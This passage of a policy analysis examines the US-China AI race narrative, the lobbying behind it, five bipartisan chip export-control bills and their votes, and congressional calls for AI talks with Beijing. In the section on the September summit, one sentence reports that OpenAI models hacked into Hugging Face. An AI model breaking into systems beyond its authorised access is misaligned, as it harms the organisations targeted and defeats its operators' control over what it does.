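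The second study is Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, who compared policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. Their corpus included laws, executive orders and strategy documents, such as the EU's AI Act, Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of each other and built a network of associations for each jurisdiction. To measure how closely two terms go together, they used normalised pointwise mutual information:

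NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of 15-word windows that contain the term *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. If two terms each appeared in 10% of windows and appeared together in 4%, four times the chance rate, the score would be 0.43.

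In the European texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" (0.52), as in the regulation of toys or medical devices. In the American texts, it was "robustness" (0.38), an engineering property. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and its closest neighbour was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same words for different things, which they call structural incommensurability, and that this makes coordination fail even when the governments want it.

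If this is right, agreement faces an obstacle unrelated to rivalry. American and Chinese negotiators could both endorse "AI safety" while one side was thinking of unreliable software and the other of social unrest. But the conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Word associations can't show that coordination is impossible, and diplomats routinely write definitions into agreements because words differ between languages. An incident channel would need a shared definition of an incident, which requires much less agreement than a shared philosophy of safety.

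None of the American terms they list as most central, or as closest to "safety", refers to China, rivalry or a race. The list includes risk, privacy, education, employment and finance. So, at least in this corpus, rivalry with China was much less prominent in the documents that set out how agencies should govern AI than it is in congressional hearings. The choice of documents probably explains part of the difference. Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, and a corpus built around his AI Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race", would look different.

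### What Chinese officials say

Chinese leaders use competitive language too. In 2018, Xi told officials to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. At the Politburo session in April 2025, he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master high-end chips and foundational software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which collects these statements, also cites a July 2023 speech to the UN Security Council in which China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others.

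Gilad Abiri, the law professor who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sees signs that such thinking has softened Chinese regulation. A draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence in advance. The final version dropped the blanket requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. Abiri is cautious about this inference because Beijing holds no open hearings on such rules, so outsiders have to guess at its reasons from public statements and successive drafts.

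Other Chinese statements put less emphasis on competition. The country's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that spread widely and had no winner. Premier Li Qiang called for "global solidarity" on AI governance at a conference in Shanghai in 2025. Both governments describe AI as a field of competition between great powers, but the belief that AGI is a finish line is much easier to find in Washington.

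### Who promoted the race story

American technology companies were citing China to support their arguments within months of Beijing's 2017 plan. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

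Much of the early lobbying that cited competition with China was about antitrust and privacy laws rather than AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has traced how the argument was used in those debates. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that antitrust bills then before the House endangered national security. Twelve former security officials sent a similar letter, and *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. A year later a US Chamber of Commerce official cited the race with China in arguing against a federal privacy bill.

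In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, urged a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. When it closed, Schmidt founded a private organisation with much the same leaders and goals. Under Biden, more senior officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would dominate. Transformer attributes this partly to Schmidt's groups and partly to researchers worried about catastrophic risk, several of whom had worked at institutions funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that a coalition of democracies should stay ahead of its rivals and restrict their access to chips.

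In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The Obsolete Newsletter called the commission's evidence threadbare.

The companies' fullest statements came in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, from faster data-centre construction to looser copyright rules. Google described a global competition and asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to test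 powerful models quickly for security risks.

Companies and investors have also made the argument to voters. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, funded a website that said a California safety bill, SB 1047, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race on Facebook and television. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they say would help China.

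The submissions, advertisements and donations are documented, as are the benefits some promoters received. Scale AI, for example, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, later took out a full-page advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". But the case that promoters don't believe what they say rests mostly on how well the story fits their interests, apart from the account of the official who thought Altman was selling something.

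But in March 2025, weeks after his advertisement, Wang joined Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in arguing against a Manhattan Project for AGI. They warned that a bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke Chinese retaliation, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. The companies also disagree about what winning requires. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world, while Anthropic wants tighter export controls. Each position suits the company that holds it, and at most one can be right, so a company's self-interest is not enough to show which claims about China are false.

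Transformer also has interests, which it discloses. Its main funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the most prominent academic critic of the AI race narrative.

### Giving up regulation to win

Abiri calls the main use of the story in Washington the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win. His clearest example is the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The House passed the ban in May 2025 as part of a larger bill, but the ban never became law.

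Sacrificing regulation to win an AI race makes sense only if three assumptions hold, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes all of them. The first is that deregulation would produce a lasting lead, but Abiri notes that the measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that regulation slows companies down a lot, but he argues that clear rules often reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that the added speed would help national security more than the lost protection would hurt it. Abiri thinks weaker oversight would help propagandists and hackers in the near term, make biological weapons accessible to more people later, and eventually leave governments with AI they can't control.

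A China hawk could draw the opposite conclusion from Abiri's point about the shrinking gap, and argue that a country with a thin lead can't risk losing it. Which argument is stronger depends on how decisive a small lead would be, the parameter that Emery-Xu and colleagues call *m*. If a few months' advantage means little, Abiri is right that it isn't worth sacrificing safety for, but if it could bring lasting dominance, a rapidly closing gap is alarming. His evidence about past regulation, much of which concerns environmental rules, doesn't show which is true.

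Abiri also claims that the race frame reduces international efforts to toothless declarations. The best support for this is what American officials have said abroad. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance openly discouraged cooperation, warning against "excessive regulation" of AI and cautioning allies against partnering with authoritarian regimes. But most of Abiri's material is about domestic law, and a president could block a state safety bill while still wanting a deal with Xi.

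### Is the race to superintelligence an American story?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, makes the stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the argument about China in The Wire China.

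They accept that the United States and China will compete over AI for now, but they dispute that China is racing to AGI. Many replies miss this distinction and cite evidence that China wants better chips or more AI exports, which only shows the competition they already accept. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin similarly calls the competition real and parts of the AGI story doubtful. Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* and say that the race isn't worth running at all.

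Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that China's top leaders have never made AGI a national priority. They see the push to spread AI through the economy as a way for China to move away from low-cost exports. The country's newest five-year plan, from March 2026, gives their view a little less support than earlier documents did. It commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious wording but puts the subject in the state's main planning document. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, so the phrase may not refer to AGI.

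China's relatively low spending is the strongest part of the argument that Beijing is not racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke find no sign of a Manhattan-style project, and Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led push would need. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. However, American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, so low spending on computing may be due more to restricted supply than to a lack of demand.

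Chinese model releases point in the other direction. The Wire China article itself says that models from Zhipu and DeepSeek matched Western frontier performance in 2024, and Alibaba's chief executive has since called AGI his company's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. An analyst writing for the Lowy Institute describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" and expects them to follow closely if an American company reaches superintelligence. He doubts that the first country to reach it would keep its monopoly for long.

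In the spring of 2026, the White House said Chinese entities had stolen American technology on an industrial scale. If they did, they want very much to keep up. But a company could copy a rival's model either to sell a cheaper chatbot without paying for frontier research or to reach AGI first, and the theft would look the same from outside. The allegations are therefore better evidence of hostility and capability than of a plan for dominance.

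Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also argue that China wants to cooperate on AI risks. They cite its work on a national AI law, a 2024 party resolution that proposed an AI security oversight system, and a safety association that Chinese researchers launched with government support in February 2025. These steps required fairly little of a government that would like to look responsible, so they are weaker evidence of its intentions than what its negotiators accepted once talks began.

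The remaining premise is that Americans built the story of an AI race and profit from it. The record of promotion above supports Ó hÉigeartaigh on the story's origins. Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. But the story could be true even if it benefits its promoters, and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts part of its basis. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. If that view became common in Beijing, the Chinese government would have a reason to start racing, whatever it thinks today. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say only that China is not "presently" racing.

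On balance, the documents available to them at the time support their view of Chinese government policy. The evidence for their view of Chinese companies is weaker, and it doesn't support the idea that the whole rivalry is invented.

### Why it matters whether China is racing

American politicians who talk about a race are only describing an existing obstacle to an agreement if Beijing is committed to reaching superintelligence first. But if China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, Washington may be refusing a deal because it has misjudged its rival, as it did when it built up its missiles around 1960.

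The second possibility may not last. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, explains how this could happen without anyone lying. When officials expect one side's gain to be the other's loss, they read precautions as hostile moves, and anyone who proposes cooperation seems to be giving up an advantage. She says this has made cooperation politically difficult, though she gives no example of a proposal that failed for that reason.

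China could also be in a middle position, following closely without trying to lead. A follower has less to lose than the leader from a cap on frontier development, so China might accept one readily, and the United States would then be the reluctant party.

### What the texts can establish

The hearings and submissions leave little doubt that politicians and companies invoke China to support policies on subjects ranging from coal to copyright. They can also establish how common this framing is, but only if someone counts. Journalists quote the members who mention China, and a hearing title such as "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party" largely determines what the opening statements will say. A proper count would cover every statement about AI in Congress over several years, calculate the share that presented AI chiefly as a contest with China, and compare the parties.

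Counting officials' references to a race would still not show how the rhetoric affects policy. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan, then allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Supporters of a ban on state AI laws told Congress it was needed to beat China, but Congress didn't enact one. In 2021, while technology companies were warning that antitrust enforcement would help Beijing, Biden signed an order declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. In each case, policy did not follow the rhetoric. Chip controls were consistent with the rhetoric, but they also had support from officials who were concerned about military uses of AI and would have wanted the controls without any talk of a race.

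To show an effect on agreements, a researcher would need different evidence, such as cases where members of Congress changed their position on talks after the language around them changed.

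## Chip export controls as the shared policy of both parties

A vote to restrict chip sales is better evidence of a consensus than a speech about the AI race with China, because the vote can anger Nvidia, the White House or both. In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress promoted five measures to deny China advanced AI chips, the machines that make them, or the use of chips located in other countries. All five had support from both parties. By December 2026, one had failed, one had passed only the House, and three were close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill.

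### What the five measures would do

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required makers of AI chips to offer them to American companies before selling them to China. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that Nvidia led a lobbying effort against the act with White House backing. Negotiators dropped the act from the defence bill at the end of 2025.

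Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the AI Overwatch Act to treat chip sales more like arms sales. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes the version that his committee approved in January 2026. Companies would need a licence to export chips above a set level of performance, and Congress could block a licence by joint resolution. Above a higher level, the bill would prohibit sales to China and other "countries of concern". For two years, that prohibition would cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation more advanced than the H200. Mast's 15 co-sponsors were all Republicans, but Banks sponsors the bill in the Senate with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat.

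The Chip Security Act targets chip smuggling. It would make chipmakers track the location of advanced chips and notify the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the legislation, lists four Republicans and four Democrats as the bill's original House sponsors.

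American export law covers shipping a restricted chip to China, but it does not explicitly cover a Chinese company renting the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for such rentals. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill, and FastDemocracy's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the Democrats Brad Sherman and Raja Krishnamoorthi among the bill's co-sponsors.

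The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron sell some of the most important ones. Under the bill, American officials would first negotiate common restrictions with allied governments, and the administration would then have to apply American controls to companies outside the United States. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the House bill. Its Democratic co-sponsors include Jared Golden and Maggie Goodlander, according to FastDemocracy's *MATCH Act*.

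| Measure | Leading supporters | Recorded vote | Position on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (R), with supporters in both parties | None on its own | Dropped from the 2026 defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Mast (R), Banks (R), Warren (D) | House committee, January 21, 2026: 42–2, one present | Cleared for the 2027 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga (R), Bill Foster (D), Tom Cotton (R) | House committee, March 26, 2026: 42–0 | Cleared for the 2027 defence bill |
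| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler (R), Krishnamoorthi (D), Dave McCormick (R) | Full House, January 12, 2026: 369–22 | Awaiting a Senate vote; AI Overwatch now has similar provisions |
| MATCH Act | Baumgartner (R), Golden (D), Pete Ricketts (R) | House committee, April 22, 2026: 36–8 | Cleared for the 2027 defence bill |

### What the votes show

The Remote Access Security Act is the only one of the five that the full House has voted on separately. Democrats voted 202–0 in favour and Republicans 167–22, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026). All 22 votes against came from the president's party, and 39 members did not vote.

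The debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), shows that the parties voted the same way for different reasons. Lawler warned that the Chinese Communist Party could use American technology through the cloud. Gabe Amo, who spoke for the Democrats, directed much of his argument against Trump. He complained that the president had repealed and not replaced a Biden rule limiting the spread of AI chips, and accused him of auctioning chips to the highest bidder.

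Amo also said that the bill "demands that the administration act", but the text only gives Commerce the power to regulate remote access and requires it to inform two congressional committees of its plans. A Commerce secretary who did nothing would not be breaking the law, so a member could vote for the bill without endorsing any particular restriction on China.

Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported that Mast's House Foreign Affairs Committee voted unanimously for chip tracking in March. On April 22 the committee took up 22 measures, nearly all on export controls, and approved every one. Its *4/22/2026 Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records no votes against ten of them. Most of the ten would strengthen or speed up the existing system, for instance by raising civil penalties and giving the government ten years to bring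 cases. One targets foreign adversaries who copy the capabilities of closed American AI models.

The MATCH Act, a much more intrusive measure, lost eight votes. A bill to let the secretaries of state, defence and energy propose export rules passed by only 25 to 19, and an amendment to a study of whether the chip controls were working failed by 19 to 25. The summary doesn't list votes by name, but the two 25–19 splits look like party-line votes. Members evidently agree more about enforcing the controls than about who should write them or, perhaps, how to judge the results.

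These votes are limited evidence. Four of the five measures never had a separate vote in the full House, and members of a foreign affairs committee probably care more about China than their colleagues do. A vote on the final defence bill will add little, since a member may vote for it to get the pay rise for soldiers and have no opinion on chips.

Still, the five measures show that the parties agree on the means as well as the goal, at least in the House, but they do not show that members oppose international agreements. The Remote Access Security Act contains nothing about negotiations with Beijing, and the other four deal with who may buy, make or use hardware. A member could vote for all five and also want talks on AI risks, as some do.

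### Congress and the president's chip sales

The sharpest disagreement is over the H200. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that records Mast released that month showed Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now classes both companies as Chinese military companies. The chipmakers had not delivered any of these chips by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

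David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the AI Overwatch Act the month after the sales were announced. He endorsed a post on X that said the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China". Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise the president to sell H200s, but that he himself advised the opposite. Only two committee members, both Republicans, voted against the bill. One was Andy Barr, who had cited the race with China to argue for burning more coal. Barr did not explain his vote, but he is another example of a politician who invoked the race without supporting the chip controls.

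The parties also split when a vote directly concerned the president. Republicans would not formally criticise what Trump had already done, even though they were willing to limit what he could do in future. Amo proposed amending the bill to state that selling H200s to China endangered national security, and the committee rejected the amendment along party lines, although the chairman opposed the sales. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to ban the sales outright but settled for a bill that would delay them and allow Congress to review them.

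The White House did not resist every part of the bills. Mast said he had drawn partly on technical help from the administration, which also helped with the Chip Security Act and gave feedback on the MATCH Act. Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get Blackwell chips, so a statutory ban on them would take away an option he says he doesn't want.

The administration is also divided. On November 16, 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres, and the next day it said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Commerce has legal authority over chip exports, but Eastland reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to issue the rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that the State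 Department helped draft the restrictions, and attributes them to newly exposed divisions within the administration. Lawmakers had criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for failing to act earlier against Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. His department said it had followed proper procedure.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped tighten the controls, also described the agreement with China on human control of military AI. He evidently did not think Washington had to choose between restricting China and negotiating with it.

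Companies that sell chips disagree with security hawks about whether the controls work. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against the hawks. The MATCH Act partly responds to it by restricting foreign chipmaking machines, without which Huawei would struggle to fill the gap. But the act would also hurt companies in allied countries, such as ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The original bill would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines there, but negotiators have softened it to allow this with American permission.

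Darrell Issa, a California Republican who voted "present" on AI Overwatch, told the committee that Congress "is not a good regulator." He suggested moving congressional review to the start of the licensing process so that it would not hold up production.

### The Nvidia scandal and the midterm elections

Congress was already advancing chip restrictions before Nvidia's troubles began. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the 2027 defence bill, and the Senate's version later included all three. A year earlier, however, the GAIN AI Act was dropped during the final negotiations, when the House and Senate were agreeing on a single text and the White House had its last chance to lobby.

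Administrations of both parties have restricted China's access to advanced chips. The first Trump administration pressed the Netherlands to block sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China, and in 2020 it restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. The Biden administration introduced broad controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In April 2025 the second Trump administration began requiring licenses to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but that summer it agreed to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

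In the November 3 elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, said he would work to keep the chip provisions in the defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Republican leaders had a reason to act before they lost their majorities, since a bill passed in December would include more of their terms. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, described a growing consensus for restrictions, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called new limits highly probable.

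The scandal and the elections came within days of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Both parties were already talking about a race with China when the GAIN AI Act failed in 2025, so that framing was clearly not enough on its own to pass the chip bills. Over the following year, Nvidia's standing in Washington and the balance of power in Congress changed. The framing may still have been necessary, because without it a company's connection to a suspected Chinese spy would have been much less damaging.

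Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the three measures on December 3. He was the last lawmaker whose agreement negotiators needed, according to people who spoke to Eastland. As of December 4, leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of Brookings said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in this one because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips.

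### Whether Congress is giving away a bargaining chip

Advanced chips are among the few things that China wants from the United States and that a president can provide quickly. If he can lift an export control himself, he can offer to do so in return for a concession from Beijing. If Congress puts the control into law, he has to persuade Congress to change the law before he can deliver.

Suppose Washington wants China to accept outside testing of its most advanced models, which would leave China worse off by 2 in invented units. In return, the president offers to license chips worth 4 to China. If he can issue the licences himself, and Chinese officials trust him to keep them in force, China comes out ahead by 2 and accepts. If Congress must approve the licences and Chinese officials think there is a 40% chance that it will, the offer is worth only 1.6, less than the 2 China would lose, and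 they refuse. They would accept only if they thought the chance of approval was above 50%.

The bills arguably obstruct agreements because, as The Business Times describes them, they would turn export controls "from an executive bargaining chip" into law that no president could trade away in informal talks. Sacks made a similar objection to AI Overwatch, but he was worried about Trump's freedom to manoeuvre against China and did not mention AI agreements.

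But an offer that depends on the president's discretion also loses value. If Chinese officials expect a 60% chance that this president or the next will cancel the licences before China can use them, the offer is again worth 1.6. Their doubts would be reasonable, because the administration that approved H200 sales in December 2025 was closing off overseas data centres eleven months later. A concession that Congress had written into law would be harder to promise but also harder to withdraw. The two governments could reduce the problem by trading in stages, with a batch of licences for each round of testing, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped.

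Fixed controls may also put more pressure on China. If the president can lift a control on his own, Xi may be able to get relief by cultivating him, without giving up anything on AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that "Trump is Xi's best option" and that China needed to negotiate with the friendlier members of his team. If Congress holds the controls in place, Chinese leaders have to offer something that Congress values. Schelling's conjecture applies here too, because the president can point to Congress as a constraint.

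Pressure works, however, only if China can end it by changing its behaviour. A ban that Congress would keep whatever China did gives Chinese leaders no reason to accept a limit on AI, and some of the bills' supporters may want such a ban. Mast has said that giving China "any advantage in this whatsoever is nonsensical". His aim is to deny China the chips, which, if it succeeds, requires no concession from Beijing. The argument about credible pressure is therefore more convincing for controls that expire, or that Congress could waive in exchange for a specific concession, than for a permanent ban.

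The five measures also differ in how much they would restrict the president. The Remote Access Security Act, which has the strongest vote behind it, would give him another control to impose or lift, and so more to bargain with. The Chip Security Act would hardly restrict him, because he could still approve sales of chips that report their location, and tracking might help inspectors under a future agreement. The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones without ruling out sales to China. The MATCH Act would restrict him more, since it directs the administration to act when talks with allies end. Restrictions that the Dutch and Japanese governments adopted themselves would be even harder to bargain with, because Washington couldn't lift them alone.

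AI Overwatch contains a weak constraint and a strong one. Under the committee's version, Congress would need a joint resolution to stop a licence, and the president could veto the resolution. In 2019 Trump vetoed three that would have blocked arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Even with 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto if every member voted. Congressional review can delay a sale and embarrass the president, but he could usually still allow it. The ban on the most advanced chips is much stronger because the president would have to get Congress to change the law before they could be sold.

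There is little sign so far that any president has used chip controls to obtain Chinese restraint on AI. Roll Call and The Business Times describe the H200 approval as a deal for a share of Nvidia's revenue, and neither mentions a Chinese commitment on AI safety. If presidents keep using the controls in tariff talks, as Meeks says Trump has done, a statute would harm AI diplomacy less than the example above suggests. It could instead prevent a president from trading away American leverage for something unrelated before serious AI negotiations begin.

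Tighter controls could also harm the talks indirectly. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rules. The trade truce between the two countries was due for renewal by January 10, 2027, and China could respond by restricting critical minerals again. A president might be able to stop such a dispute from spreading to the AI dialogue by loosening a chip rule, but under a statutory ban he would have to offer something else.

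How much Congress takes away from Trump depends heavily on how long the ban would last, and reports disagree about that. Lau and colleagues describe the revised AI Overwatch Act as a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Eastland, writing a few days later, says it would last at least 18 months. If Trump signed an 18-month ban in December 2026, it could expire in June 2028, leaving him about seven months in office. He could negotiate during the ban by promising to license sales once it ended, though the Blackwell would be an old chip by then and China might not want to pay much for it.

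## Members of Congress who ask for AI talks with China

Several of the Democrats who support the chip measures have also asked for talks with Beijing. In April 2026, a senator who proposed cooperating with China on AI safety looked isolated in Washington. By the end of September, at least 48 members of Congress, nearly all of them Democrats, had signed a letter or sponsored a bill in favour of AI diplomacy with China.

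### The Sanders event and its critics

On April 29, Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion at the Capitol with Max Tegmark of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Xue called the story of a US–China AI race inaccurate. He accepted that the two countries were rivals, but wanted them to find "safe zones" for joint work, such as safety standards and technical protocols. Zeng said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a call to stop superintelligence, which would require Chinese developers to stop too if governments followed it.

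Criticism of the event began before it was held. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also objected. Fox News described Sanders as "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials", and a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

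Some of this was about the guests. Xue told the audience that he and Zeng had worked on the committee that drew up China's AI governance principles, so a critic could reasonably ask how freely either could speak about Beijing's intentions. Calling them "officials" still overstates their role, since both head research institutes.

Fox also cited critics who thought Sanders's policies would slow American developers. A month earlier, Sanders had announced a bill for a moratorium on AI data centres. A country that stopped building data centres before it had a deal would give up some of its lead without getting anything in return, and its negotiators would have less to offer afterwards.

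Others doubt that China would keep its word. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor's *Debatable* in May that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. Senior Trump administration officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). Such doubts are a much more serious objection to limits on development than to an incident channel.

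Bessent objected to foreigners influencing American rules, so he could still support talks between governments. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent himself described plans for such talks. Sanders had already cited that visit in his own defence. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), he told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down too.

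Sen. Bernie Sanders wanted more than a meeting of scientists. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which his office released on May 11, he asked Trump and Xi to let scientists share technical information and agree on "AI redlines", to ensure that models were safe, and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. At the time of the event, Responsible Statecraft described him as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the danger from AI.

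### Two letters before the September summit

The mood changed over the summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. In September, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned in protest, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Some Democrats demanded emergency legislation. The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson refused to rush, saying, "We will lose the race to China". His remark was an argument against domestic rules and did not address whether to talk to Beijing.

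On September 18, six days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Washington, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Gregory Meeks led the letter with Ami Bera of California, the senior Democrat on the East Asia subcommittee, and Sara Jacobs, also of California. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four requests:

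- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a standing channel for emergencies and reports of anomalous events
- work to stop advanced AI capabilities from spreading to third parties
- dialogue between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety

The signatories described the purpose as "focused and practical". They wrote that the two countries disagreed about much but were vulnerable to the same risks, including engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure. This is a national security argument, and a member could accept it while still seeing AI as a race with China.

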